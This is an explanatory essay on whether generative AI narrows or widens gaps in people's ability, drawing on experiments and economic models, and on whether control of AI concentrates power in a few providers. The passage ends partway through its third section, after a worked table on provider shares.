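# Does AI assistance make people more equal in ability, and what would that mean for the concentration of power?

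## What it means to level ability and to concentrate power

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and analysis in answer to ordinary written requests. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, made it familiar to the public. Economists soon began to test how it affects people's work, and many found that people who did a task badly on their own improved more than people who already did it well. Levelling means this narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger people when both use AI. Other researchers have found amplification, in which stronger people get more out of the same AI and pull further ahead.

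Building the strongest AI systems takes specialised chips, large data centres and a great deal of money, and only a few companies have all of these. We therefore need to ask both whether AI makes its users more alike in what they can do and how much power the companies that supply it have over them. Users could become equally capable and still depend on the same few companies.

### Skill and assisted performance

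In ordinary speech, "ability" can mean either underlying skill, which is what a person can do alone, or assisted performance, which is what the same person can do with AI. Much of the disagreement about levelling comes from using one word for both. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an experiment with Argentine adults, calling them "underlying skills" and "effective productivity in task execution".

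*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes a person's immediate output from what they learn. Y is the output, such as an essay, code or a solved problem. K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of AI use. Learning is the difference K₁ − K₀, which can't be inferred from a rise in Y. This is because recalling, checking and correcting one's own mistakes help build the skill, even though they feel like a nuisance. An assistant that takes them over can improve the output while removing the practice.

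Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured the same people before, during and after access to help. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. In the middle phase, about two thirds of them could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the place of one object. Wu and colleagues then used each person's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the final phase, when everyone worked alone. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for the rest. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of people who ask.

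In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI finished a round holding an average of 27.26 of 64 discs, against 21.52 for players without it, but they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help. Players who did better with AI tended to do somewhat worse alone (a correlation of −0.307, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

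AI assistance can either weaken or strengthen people's unaided ability, and Fan reviews trials that found each effect. In one, school pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam that followed. In another, access to an assistant raised people's scores on a later unaided test. A person's performance with AI is therefore poor evidence of how well they would do without it.

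### Measuring a gap

Suppose one clerk answers 10 letters a day without AI and a better clerk answers 20. AI brings the weaker clerk up to 20. Whether the performance gap has narrowed depends on how AI affects the better clerk's output and on how one measures the gap.

| | Weaker clerk | Better clerk | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| AI adds 10 letters to each | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 10 |
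| AI adds 6 letters to each and raises each clerk's own output by 40 per cent | 20 | 34 | 1.7 | 14 |
| AI doubles each clerk's output | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 20 |

In the case with 20 and 34 letters, whether the weaker clerk gained more depends on the measure. The weaker clerk gained 100 per cent and the better clerk 70 per cent, so the ratio between them shrank. But the weaker clerk gained 10 letters and the better clerk 14, so the difference between them grew.

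Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, start from the case where AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. They reason that a novice and an expert who ask for a draft get much the same draft. They write a worker's output as hφ + αA, where h is the worker's skill, φ is how much the task rewards skill, and αA is what the AI contributes. Because αA is the same for every worker, it doesn't change the absolute gap between two workers' outputs. The relative gap shrinks because both workers produce more. If AI also multiplies what skill is worth, the absolute gap grows.

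The choice of measure also matters outside the laboratory. *Is global inequality rising or falling?*, a brief from the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, reports that over three decades world income inequality fell in relative terms but rose in absolute terms. Incomes in populous poor countries such as China grew faster than those in rich countries, but rich countries started with such high incomes that their slower growth still added more money.

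In many experiments, researchers instead report gaps in standard deviations (SDs). An SD measures how widely scores spread around their average, so researchers can use it to compare gaps on different tests, such as writing and coding. If scores follow a bell curve, a lead of half an SD puts the average member of the stronger group above about 69 per cent of the weaker group. As long as researchers use the same SD throughout, such as the SD among people working without AI, a gap in SDs is a measure of difference, like the difference in letters, and not a ratio.

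### Four levels of equality

People can become more equal in task performance, pay, total income and power, and equality in each of these can change without a change in the next.

The two clerks' output may converge while their employer keeps paying by seniority, or finds that one clerk with AI is enough and lets the other go. Pay is also only part of income for people who receive dividends, rent or profits. If AI makes capital more profitable, those who own a lot of it gain even when wages become more equal.

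*AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), simulates that last possibility in a model fitted to British households. Around 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income hold jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, against 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. In the model, AI therefore reduces high wages the most. But high earners also own the most shares and other high-return assets, and the returns on those assets rise. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 100 (one person has everything), falls by 1.73 points for wages and rises by 7.18 points for wealth. The fall in wage inequality is the less robust result. It shrinks, and may disappear, when AI in the model also makes highly paid workers more productive as well as replacing some of their work.

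### Power

Power is the ability to decide outcomes for others or to withhold what they need. This definition combines two common ideas. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay in the newsletter Governing Transformative AI, draws on the sociologist Max Weber and stresses getting the outcome one favours even when others resist. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes economic power as the ability to "allocate or withhold resources".

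The sociologist Richard Emerson explained why withholding matters so much. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, so "X has power" means nothing until we say over whom. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. A usually depends on B too, because A wants something from B. In practice, this dependence gives A bargaining power, since A can get better terms when B would lose something if A refused or left.

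Concentration of control, in which few parties decide who may use AI, at what price and for what purpose, is a narrower condition than concentration of wealth or market share. A millionaire whose business runs on a single supplier's product is rich but depends on that supplier, and Emerson left possessions out of his general theory because their use varies so much from one relation to the next. A company with most of the customers has little power over them if they can switch immediately at no cost, while a small firm can stop a whole factory if it makes the only part that fits. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* likewise leaves open whether concentration in AI harms competition until there is evidence on how the firms behave.

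Emerson's account also links power to skill. Suppose AI doubles a person's output but their unaided skill stays the same. They would lose half their current output if access ended, so the provider (the company that trains the model and sells or grants access to it) has gained more power over them, unless they can easily find a comparable model elsewhere. If they had doubled their output by learning instead, they would keep that gain even without access to the model.

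### The layers of AI supply

Most users see only the application, the top layer of the AI supply chain. When someone asks a writing tool to draft a letter, the tool passes the request to a model, the trained system that composes the reply. The model runs in a data centre, on thousands of specialised chips. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, counts training data and the tools for handling it as a fifth layer, alongside applications, models, data centres and chips.

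Different firms work at each stage of the AI supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips, SK Hynix in South Korea makes the memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that chip factories use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, run data centres and rent out computing over the internet, a service called the cloud. Chips and data centres are together called compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train leading models, as do Alibaba and Tencent in China. These companies also make applications, as do many smaller ones that build on other companies' models.

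Several of the giants work at most or all of the layers. Frost and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, are among the leaders in models but sell little compute and get much of what they need through partnerships. The two companies can therefore set terms for a small firm that builds an application on their model, but they must accept terms from whoever supplies their chips and data centres.

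Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the maker's continuing permission, so the maker cannot cut users off. Users still need chips to run it.

### What an experiment can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The two groups should then be alike in skill, motivation and everything else, so any difference in results too large to be luck comes from the AI. If the researchers also know how well each person did beforehand, they can see whether weaker or stronger people gained more. Such experiments are the best evidence on levelling. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies, eight of them randomised and two that use natural events in a similar way. Seven report that the gap between weaker and stronger people narrowed, and three report that it widened.

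Such a result is specific to the task studied and the technology at the time. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that over 70 per cent of experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks, where novices tend to gain most. The evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

Better AI can also reverse the result, as in this small example in the spirit of Benzell and Myers's model. A job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks. A strong worker has skill 4 at both and produces 4, while a weak worker has skill 1 at both and produces 1. If AI can do the first task at level 4, the weak worker hands that task over and produces 2, the strong worker gains nothing, and the difference in output drops from 3 to 2. If the AI improves to level 16, both workers hand the task over and produce 8 and 4. The difference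 is now 4, wider than it was without AI, because the strong worker's lead in the second task counts for more. The ratio of their outputs falls from 4 to 2 with the level-4 AI and stays at 2 with the level-16 AI. An experimenter who tested only the level-4 AI would correctly report levelling but could not foresee that a better AI would widen the difference.

These experiments do not measure how AI affects hiring, because they hold the workers and the job fixed. Benzell and Myers note that this rules out people changing jobs and employers rearranging tasks. Lichtinger adds in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that a trial in which everyone receives a tool and a task cannot capture a firm's decision to close a post or never open it. Outside experiments, junior and senior workers also do different work. A first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients, and AI may be able to take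 over the memos.

Ownership is even harder to study with experiments. Researchers can randomly assign access to a model, but the provider sets the terms of that access, and those terms are the same for every group. Comparing the groups therefore can't show who will own the models or what the owners will charge.

### Three views

One view is that AI makes people more equal in ability and so spreads power. It builds on the economist David Autor's suggestion that AI could let people with limited training do work that used to require long education. A rival view is that AI most benefits people who already have knowledge, judgement and resources, and so widens their lead. A third view, which Chen and Meng set out as a formal model, is that people become more equal at their tasks while value and control pass to the few who own the models, data and computers.

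## The case that AI levels people and so spreads power

David Autor's *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) argues that AI could let people with less formal training do some of the work that only doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors do now. Autor describes this as achievable if people use AI well, and says it is not a forecast. Google helped fund his work.

Expert work pays well when it is necessary and few people can do it. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who help pedestrians across the road. Both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, while most states don't require any for crossing guards.

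In Autor's account, computers made such differences larger. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written down, so computers took over much of the work of bookkeepers, typists and clerks. Doctors and lawyers kept their work because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down. Computers also helped them by making information easier to get and giving them more time to decide what to do with it. Modern AI learns from examples, so it can acquire some tacit knowledge. Autor calls it an "inversion technology" because it could reverse this effect of computers by helping many more workers make decisions that experts now make.

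### Supplying what a person lacks

On this view, weaker performers gain most because AI supplies the skills they lack. Autor cites early experiments in which the less skilled writers and customer service workers improved most. Cruces and colleagues found that AI narrowed the gap between Argentine adults with more and less schooling when they answered a business problem. They attribute this to the less schooled adults having had less practice in abstract reasoning and complex writing. The AI could do much of this for them, while people with more schooling needed the help less.

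Suppose a diagnosis takes two skills, examining the patient and knowing which diseases fit the symptoms, and is only as good as the weaker skill. A doctor scores 7 out of 10 at both. A nurse scores 7 at examining but 3 at knowing the diseases, so the nurse's diagnoses score 3. An AI that supplies this knowledge at level 7 raises the nurse's diagnoses to 7 and leaves the doctor's at 7. Someone with no training, who scores 1 at both, stays at 1 because the AI cannot examine the patient.

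Autor likewise expects AI to help people with some training more than it helps complete beginners. He imagines an amateur following a YouTube video to replace an old fuse box. If the fuse box turns out to differ from the one in the video, the amateur risks a shock or a fire, whereas a trained electrician could use the same video safely.

In the United States, nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with an additional master's degree, diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, as only physicians once could. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. AI did not create this role. Electronic medical records helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, but David Autor attributes the role mainly to new training programmes, a certification system and a hard fight with the American Medical Association, the doctors' lobby,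 over what the law let nurses do. He thinks AI could now extend the care they provide. In Conversable Economist's *AI and jobs interview with David Autor* (2026), he makes the same case for X-ray technicians and for people in repair and construction, who could take on jobs that would otherwise require a higher qualification.

Richard Baldwin (2024), an economist at the business school IMD, is more confident that this will happen. Top professionals rely on patterns they have learned to recognise over long careers. He argues that where data capture this experience, AI can reproduce it at no cost, which makes it less valuable. A nurse would gain more from medical AI than a doctor would. Baldwin therefore expects new middle-income jobs between doctors and nurses, and between lawyers and paralegals.

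### From ability to power

Autor writes mainly about work and pay, while others argue that wide access to AI would also spread power. The argument, assembled here from several authors, has six premises.

| | Premise | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI supplies knowledge and judgement that weaker performers lack, so they improve most. | Ability |
| 2 | People with some training can therefore do work that only experts could do before. | Ability |
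| 3 | Professions lose the power they had because few people could do their work. | Power among users |
| 4 | Small firms and single founders can do what once took a large staff, so they depend less on investors and employers. | Power among users |
| 5 | Individuals with AI can get better terms from companies and governments. | Power among users |
| 6 | Competition makes AI cheap and each provider easy to replace, so providers do not gain the power that others lose. | Control of AI |

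If premises 1 to 5 were true and premise 6 false, people could depend less on doctors and employers but more on the companies that supply their AI. Autor defends only the first three premises. He warns that if AI made human expertise worthless, most wealth would go to the owners of AI patents.

### Professions lose their hold

Autor writes that AI could "temper the monopoly power" of doctors over medical care, lawyers over legal documents and programmers over code. In Emerson's terms, patients depend less on doctors when they can get the same care from someone else. Autor also expects prices to fall. He cites an estimate that over four decades American healthcare prices rose by around 200 per cent relative to household incomes, and education prices by around 600 per cent. Both rose partly because highly trained people became more expensive to employ.

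Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* how automation can open an occupation to more people. When machines take over its hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so more enter the occupation and pay tends to fall. If machines instead take over the easiest tasks, fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise.

Computers affected two groups of American clerks in opposite ways over about four decades. Inventory clerks lost the complicated work of tracking stock and calculating prices. Their numbers grew by 175 per cent and their wages fell by 13 per cent. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic but kept the harder problems. Their numbers fell by 32 per cent and their wages rose by 39 per cent.

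Opening a profession to more people therefore hurts those already in it. Autor told his interviewer that workers rarely retrain for a very different skilled occupation in mid-career, so their children may take up the new work instead. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson list "expertise-leveling" among five kinds of technological change, and regard only one kind, the creation of new tasks, as unambiguously good for workers.

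### Small firms and founders need less help

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, said he wants everyone to have a "personal superintelligence", an AI that exceeds human abilities and works towards its user's goals. Others in the industry, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

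A year later, Mark Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* made the economic case at more length. He observes that people are starting to be able to turn ideas into businesses without raising money or building large teams. He expects small groups to run companies "at significant scale", and he expects more companies with fewer people in each. Founders who do not need investors or a large staff do not have to accept terms from either. Zuckerberg argues that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, so the benefit depends on everyone having it.

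In *Power to the people*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have disproportionately benefited ordinary people, reversing the usual order in which technology spreads. Electricity, computers and GPS reached governments and companies before individuals, because new technology is usually scarce, expensive and hard to use.

Meta has a commercial interest in wide use of AI. It plans to offer free versions and charge for more computing power. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that advertising, which brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter, pays for the computers that the essay describes.

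### Individuals bargain on better terms

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He extends the reasoning to politics and business, where people with capable AI could keep one another, companies, and governments in check.

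Sam Altman (2026) makes a similar case for wide access in *Our principles*. Altman heads OpenAI, which sells access to its models. He describes a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way", and he prefers the second. He wants to give as many people as possible access to AI, but adds that access is not enough and that democratic processes, rather than laboratories alone, should shape the main decisions about AI.

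Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, say that OpenAI aims to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They expect people to use it to make sense of a medical bill or a legal decision, or to start a small business. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Autor criticises this definition because it treats AI as a replacement for people's skills, whereas he thinks the most valuable tools add to them.

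*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by the policy researcher Séb Krier, describes in more detail how individuals could gain bargaining power. Krier works at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could agree on a payment without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice they rarely do, because it is hard to find everyone affected, settle terms and enforce the deal. Krier expects AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions on their own towards a goal a person has set, to do most of this at very little cost.

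Suppose a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 homes. One resident who objects has little bargaining power, and most people don't have time to organise the rest. Krier imagines that the residents' AI agents could almost instantly form a coalition, which he calls a "digital union", and name a single price for accepting the pollution. To stop anyone from holding out for an absurd sum, each resident could privately state the least they would accept, and software would combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who overstated their minimum would risk losing the deal without getting a larger share.

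Krier's scheme still needs a government. Courts must enforce the agreements, and the law must first settle whether the factory has a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean air. He concedes that this starting point affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell such a right cheaply. For people who cannot afford a good agent, he suggests public vouchers, like school vouchers, or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone.

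*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for consumers, notes that much will depend on whether the agents work within one company's platform or across several.

### Why providers would not take the power instead

A person who uses AI systems as a lawyer, tutor and negotiator depends on the companies that provide them. Those who argue that AI spreads power answer that competition will turn AI into a commodity, with sellers' products so similar that buyers can choose on price.

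Krier argues that users who dislike a provider's rules can switch to a competitor. He expects switching to become almost effortless, partly because people don't stay with an AI service to be with their friends, as they do with a social network. Many companies can also adapt existing models and sell their own versions. An agent that served its maker at the user's expense would therefore lose customers. He also expects prices to fall so far that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

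Zuckerberg calls AI "likely the most competitive industry in history" and says that rivals copy innovations within months. He also supports open-weight models, which users can keep, though he wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released this way. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta is now releasing one, Muse Glimmer, and plans to follow it with an open-weight version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg promises people who pay for extra computing power an auction that will give everyone the lowest possible price. Altman aims to lower prices by building enough data centres, and improving the technology enough, that the cost of running AI falls steeply.

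Baldwin accepts that the leading developers may become near-monopolies, but he expects them to charge low prices and sell to as many people as possible, as Microsoft did with Office. A few owners might become enormously rich, but he argues that their wealth, like that of football stars, would matter little to other people as long as most are doing better. Baldwin considers what people earn and pay, while Krier also considers whether they can leave a provider.

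Zuckerberg himself describes how rivalry could fail. An AI system that improved itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then become more powerful than everyone else combined, even with a fraction of the world's computers. He hopes several companies will reach this stage at about the same time, and wants them to build enough computing capacity to keep up while still devoting most of it to their users' goals.

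## The case that AI rewards those already ahead

One view is that AI helps people more if they already have more skill and money. Someone who knows what to ask for, recognises a wrong answer and can pay for a better model gets more out of AI than someone who can do none of these things. The rival view is that AI adds the same competent draft to everyone's work, which lets weaker performers catch up.

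Economists call a technology "skill-biased" when it raises demand for skilled people more than for others. Many past technologies did this, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI may strengthen the tendency. An early experiment also cast doubt on the idea that AI makes people more equal. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave three reading and writing tasks to 1,041 British adults and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT (*No Great Equalizer*, 2023). In most cases, performance gaps narrowed slightly among people in similar occupations, but not between people with more and less education, and younger people gained more than older ones.

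AI could amplify existing advantages in three ways. Experts choose better problems and catch more of the AI's mistakes. Agents let one able person direct much more work. People with money can buy more and better AI.

### Choosing what to work on

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) describe a worker who improves a product step by step. At each step the worker spots something to improve with probability γ, and the process ends the first time the worker spots nothing. The worker makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average. If each is worth M, net of effort, the whole process is worth M × γ/(1 − γ) on average.

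A designer who spots the next improvement half the time makes one improvement on average before getting stuck, while one who spots it 80 per cent of the time makes four. If each improvement is worth 1, an AI that doubles that value raises their output from 1 and 4 to 2 and 8. The ratio between them stays the same, but the difference grows from 3 to 6.

AI also replaces some of the skill needed to carry out an improvement, such as drawing or calculating, which helps people who are bad at those tasks. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect that inequality may fall at first, as this skill loses value, and rise later, as better tools make differences in judgement matter more. They suggest that the levelling found in early AI studies may belong to the first stage.

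Judgement also matters after the AI answers. A more accurate diagnosis is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know which treatment suits each disease. In the model, this kind of judgement usually becomes more valuable with AI, unless the doctor relies on the AI so much that the quality of the work falls.

### Noticing when the AI is wrong

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model a worker whose output depends on skill, effort and AI assistance. Effort is a burden, so people stop when the burden of a little more would outweigh what it adds. An AI that always works lets people with a given level of skill put in less effort without producing less. An AI that sometimes fails can affect novices and experts differently.

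Suppose a finished task is worth 1. A novice's skill contributes 0.2 and an expert's 0.6, and each unit of effort adds 1 to the task but subtracts 0.5 from the worker's net benefit. Without AI, the novice finishes the task with 0.8 units of effort and the expert with 0.4. Now suppose both have an AI that does the whole task 80 per cent of the time and contributes nothing otherwise.

The novice can't tell whether the AI has failed. Effort helps only when it has, which is in 20 per cent of cases, so a unit of effort adds 0.2 on average, less than the 0.5 needed to justify it. The novice therefore stops trying and produces 0.84 on average. The expert recognises each failure, adds the missing 0.4 and always finishes. Both produced the same before, but now the expert produces more. The novice's choice was sensible, because it saved a lot of effort for a small loss of output.

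Aouad and colleagues then let skill change over time. Effort builds skill, and skill decays without it. Experts who step in when the AI fails keep practising, while novices who accept whatever it produces do not. The population can end up with many skilled people, many unskilled people and few in between. In the model, this split never happens if everyone is equally good at checking AI. If people differ, whether it happens depends on how reliable the AI is, how burdensome effort is and how fast skills decay. The proof covers only a simple case like the one above, where output rises in proportion to skill, effort and assistance until the task is finished.

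In the model, a better assistant can also lower average output in the long run if people lose more skill than the AI makes up for.

Some trials fit this account. In one that Aouad and colleagues cite, software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a later test of what they had learned. Developers who asked the AI about concepts or adapted its suggestions by hand kept their skills. In a university debating competition, stronger students gained more from AI because they made better use of the information it gave them.

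### Directing agents

The best-known model of how AI could amplify existing advantages is *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, Journal of Political Economy, 2025). In the model, the most knowledgeable people gain most from AI that can do whole jobs on its own, while the least knowledgeable gain most from AI that can only advise.

People in the model differ only in knowledge, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Problems, such as answering a customer's question or drafting a contract, differ only in difficulty, so anyone who can solve a hard one can also solve every easier one. Someone who is stuck can ask a colleague who knows more, which takes up the colleague's time even if the colleague can't solve the problem either.

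Firms therefore give problems first to less knowledgeable people, the workers, who pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, the solvers, who deal only with those. Suppose a solver spends half as long on a request for help as a worker spends attempting a problem. A worker who solves 30 problems in 100 passes on 70, which take up 35 per cent of a solver's time, so a solver can support just under three such workers. If each worker can solve 70, a solver can support nearly seven. Knowledge is worth more to a solver than to a worker because a solver applies it to a whole team's problems.

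AI gives firms a supply of identical agents, which they run on rented computers. Suppose an AI can solve 70 out of 100 problems. As an adviser, it raises a person who can solve 30 of them to 70, but adds nothing for someone who can already solve the same 70. If the AI can also work alone, a firm can give it the problems directly, so it competes with the person who solves 30. Someone who can solve nearly all 100 can direct several of these agents and deal with the problems they can't solve.

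Ide and Talamàs draw their graphs for an economy in which people range evenly from those who can solve no problems to those who can solve all of them, and handling a request for help takes half as long as attempting a problem. The table applies their equations to that economy, with an AI that solves 70 in 100 problems. It shows pay for the time it takes to attempt 100 problems, in units of the value of one solved problem.

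| Problems in 100 a person can solve alone | Pay without AI | Pay with AI that only advises | Pay with AI that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 70 | 35 |
| 30 | 50 | 70 | 47 |
| 70 | 76 | 81 | 70 |
| 100 | 158 | 139 | 200 |

The price of AI explains much of this. An AI that can only advise has no other use, and in the model there is more computing power than people seeking advice can use, so the price of the AI falls to zero. A person who can solve 30 problems alone therefore keeps the full value of the 70 solved with the AI's help.

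An autonomous AI could solve problems itself instead of advising, so renting it full-time costs 70. Advising the person who solves 30 takes 35 per cent of its time and costs 24.5, which would leave that person 45.5. With help from a human solver, the person keeps slightly more, 47, but still less than the 50 they earned before AI.

The person who can solve every problem can support nearly seven autonomous agents. Together they solve 667 problems, of which 467 cover the cost of the agents and the expert keeps 200. An AI that can only advise is less useful to this expert because it can't take on the routine work. It also competes with experts as a source of advice, so human solvers lose some of their workers to it and have to accept a smaller share of what the remaining teams produce. That is why the person who solves 70 problems gains a little from this AI despite learning nothing from it.

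A better autonomous AI can also help the least knowledgeable people. If it solves 85 problems in 100, its advice is worth paying for, and a person who can solve none earns 42.5 instead of 36. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's then lose. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, so a rule against autonomy would make pay more equal but reduce output.

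### What the result depends on

Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI on the same terms. They also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but there is still more work than people and AI can do together. If there were more computing power than work for it to do, everyone who knew less than the AI would become unemployed.

Asking for help must also be easy enough that firms prefer teams to people working alone. When it is hard, autonomous AI can hurt even the most knowledgeable people. The AI must also know less than the best people, because the most knowledgeable would certainly lose if it could solve every problem.

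Nobody in the model learns from AI or loses skill by relying on it, so the model leaves out the changes that Aouad and colleagues study. It also compares two extremes, while most real systems fall between them. For example, a legal AI may review documents by itself but can't argue a case in court.

The distinction between advice and autonomous work could still explain why studies disagree. Ide and Talamàs note that the experiments that found levelling mostly tested AI that advises people, such as software that suggests replies for customer service staff to send. They contrast this with Klarna, a payments company that used OpenAI's models to automate over 700 customer service roles. Experiments with the first kind of AI can't show who gains from the second. They also cite research in investment banks, where junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over work that juniors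 used to do. Their model predicts this, because the best solvers switch from helping people to directing AI. But they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Buying more and better AI

Everyone in Ide and Talamàs's model has access to the same AI, so differences in wealth would add to the differences it predicts. A person using an assistant can read and act on only so many answers in a day, so extra money buys little. Agents need less of the user's time, so extra money buys more. A lawyer who can pay for 50 agents can investigate far more than an equally able lawyer who can pay for two, at least until checking the agents' work takes up the whole day.

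This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that courts would be fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. A company could buy a hundred times as much legal work as the tenant it is suing. If AI companies charge for extra computing power, as Meta plans to, the company can also outbid the tenant because it has more money at stake. And people who earn more with AI can spend the extra income on more AI.

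How much this matters depends on how soon extra AI stops helping. Krier observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The same is true of AI if a cheap model already finds the winning argument, but not if a stronger model, or the same model given more time, keeps finding better arguments.

### How improvement can reverse the effect

Even when everyone has equal access, a better AI can undo the levelling that a weaker one produced. In the earlier example based on Benzell and Myers's model, one worker was better at both tasks. The difference in output narrowed as the AI improved, but only until the AI matched that worker at the task it took over.

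When people have opposite strengths, the result depends on which task AI improves. Suppose output is again the square root of the product of two skills. One consultant scores 16 at analysis and 1 at writing, so produces 4. A colleague scores 1 at analysis and 4 at writing, so produces 2. An AI that writes at level 4 raises the first consultant's output to 8 but doesn't help the colleague, so the difference grows from 2 to 6. An AI that analyses at level 4 raises the colleague's output to 4, equal to the first consultant's. If that AI improves to level 16, the colleague produces 8 and overtakes the first consultant, who still produces 4.

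To predict who gains, we therefore need to know whether the same people are good at everything, as well as how good the AI is. Benzell and Myers find that people who do well on the mathematical part of an American university entrance test tend to do well on the verbal part too (the correlation is 0.61). They suggest this helps explain why most experiments so far have found levelling. The AI in those experiments was generally better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the strongest. The exceptions they list are investment analysis, debating and entrepreneurship, the last from a trial in Kenya.

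An AI that writes well could widen gaps inside a firm even if it narrowed them across the economy. Suppose a firm hires people of similar overall ability. Those who are unusually good at analysis will tend to be worse at writing, because someone excellent at both would work for a stronger firm. With AI to help them write, the best analysts could then pull ahead of their colleagues.

In Benzell and Myers' model, the gap closes most quickly when AI improves evenly across tasks, but it disappears only if AI does all of them. As long as people still do some of the work, those who are best at that part stay ahead. Benzell and Myers also assume that everyone is equally good at using AI and knows when to use it. This leaves out people like Aouad and colleagues' novice, who can't tell when the AI has failed.

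### As agents replace assistants

Garicano (2025), whose theory of firms Ide and Talamàs extend, distinguishes four outcomes by how capable AI is and whether it works alone. If AI only advises people, basic AI helps novices and expert AI brings a "Great Compression" of wages. Basic AI that works alone takes over routine work, which shuts out people starting their careers and benefits those at the top. If AI that works alone surpasses nearly everyone, it does most tasks without people, an outcome he calls "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

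The amplification view predicts that, for now, agents will shrink or reverse the levelling seen with assistants. People who mainly do routine work would lose first. Those who can set good goals and check the results would earn more, and people who spend more on agents would pull further ahead. This prediction would be wrong if novices did as well as experts on open-ended work when both used the same agents.

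If AI does reward those already ahead, power among users would also become more concentrated. A lawyer who directs seven agents instead of three junior colleagues no longer depends on those colleagues, who lose bargaining power. The founders Zuckerberg describes could still build companies with few employees, but those who succeeded would mostly be people who already had good judgement or the money to pay for agents.

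Experts would keep this advantage only while agents needed them to choose the work or correct it. If agents could do both better than any person, knowledge would earn people much less, and more of the income would go to whoever owned the computers the agents ran on.

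## The case that users become more equal while control concentrates

The levelling and amplification views differ on which users gain most from AI. On a third view, users can become more equal while the companies that supply the AI gain power over all of them.

### How both can happen at once

Suppose two workers produce 50 and 100 units. With AI they produce 110 and 130, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.18. Only one provider sells the AI, and it charges each worker half of what they gain.

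| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Ratio | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output without AI | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Output with AI, before paying for it | 110 | 130 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Kept if the provider takes half the gain | 80 | 115 | 1.44 | 45 |
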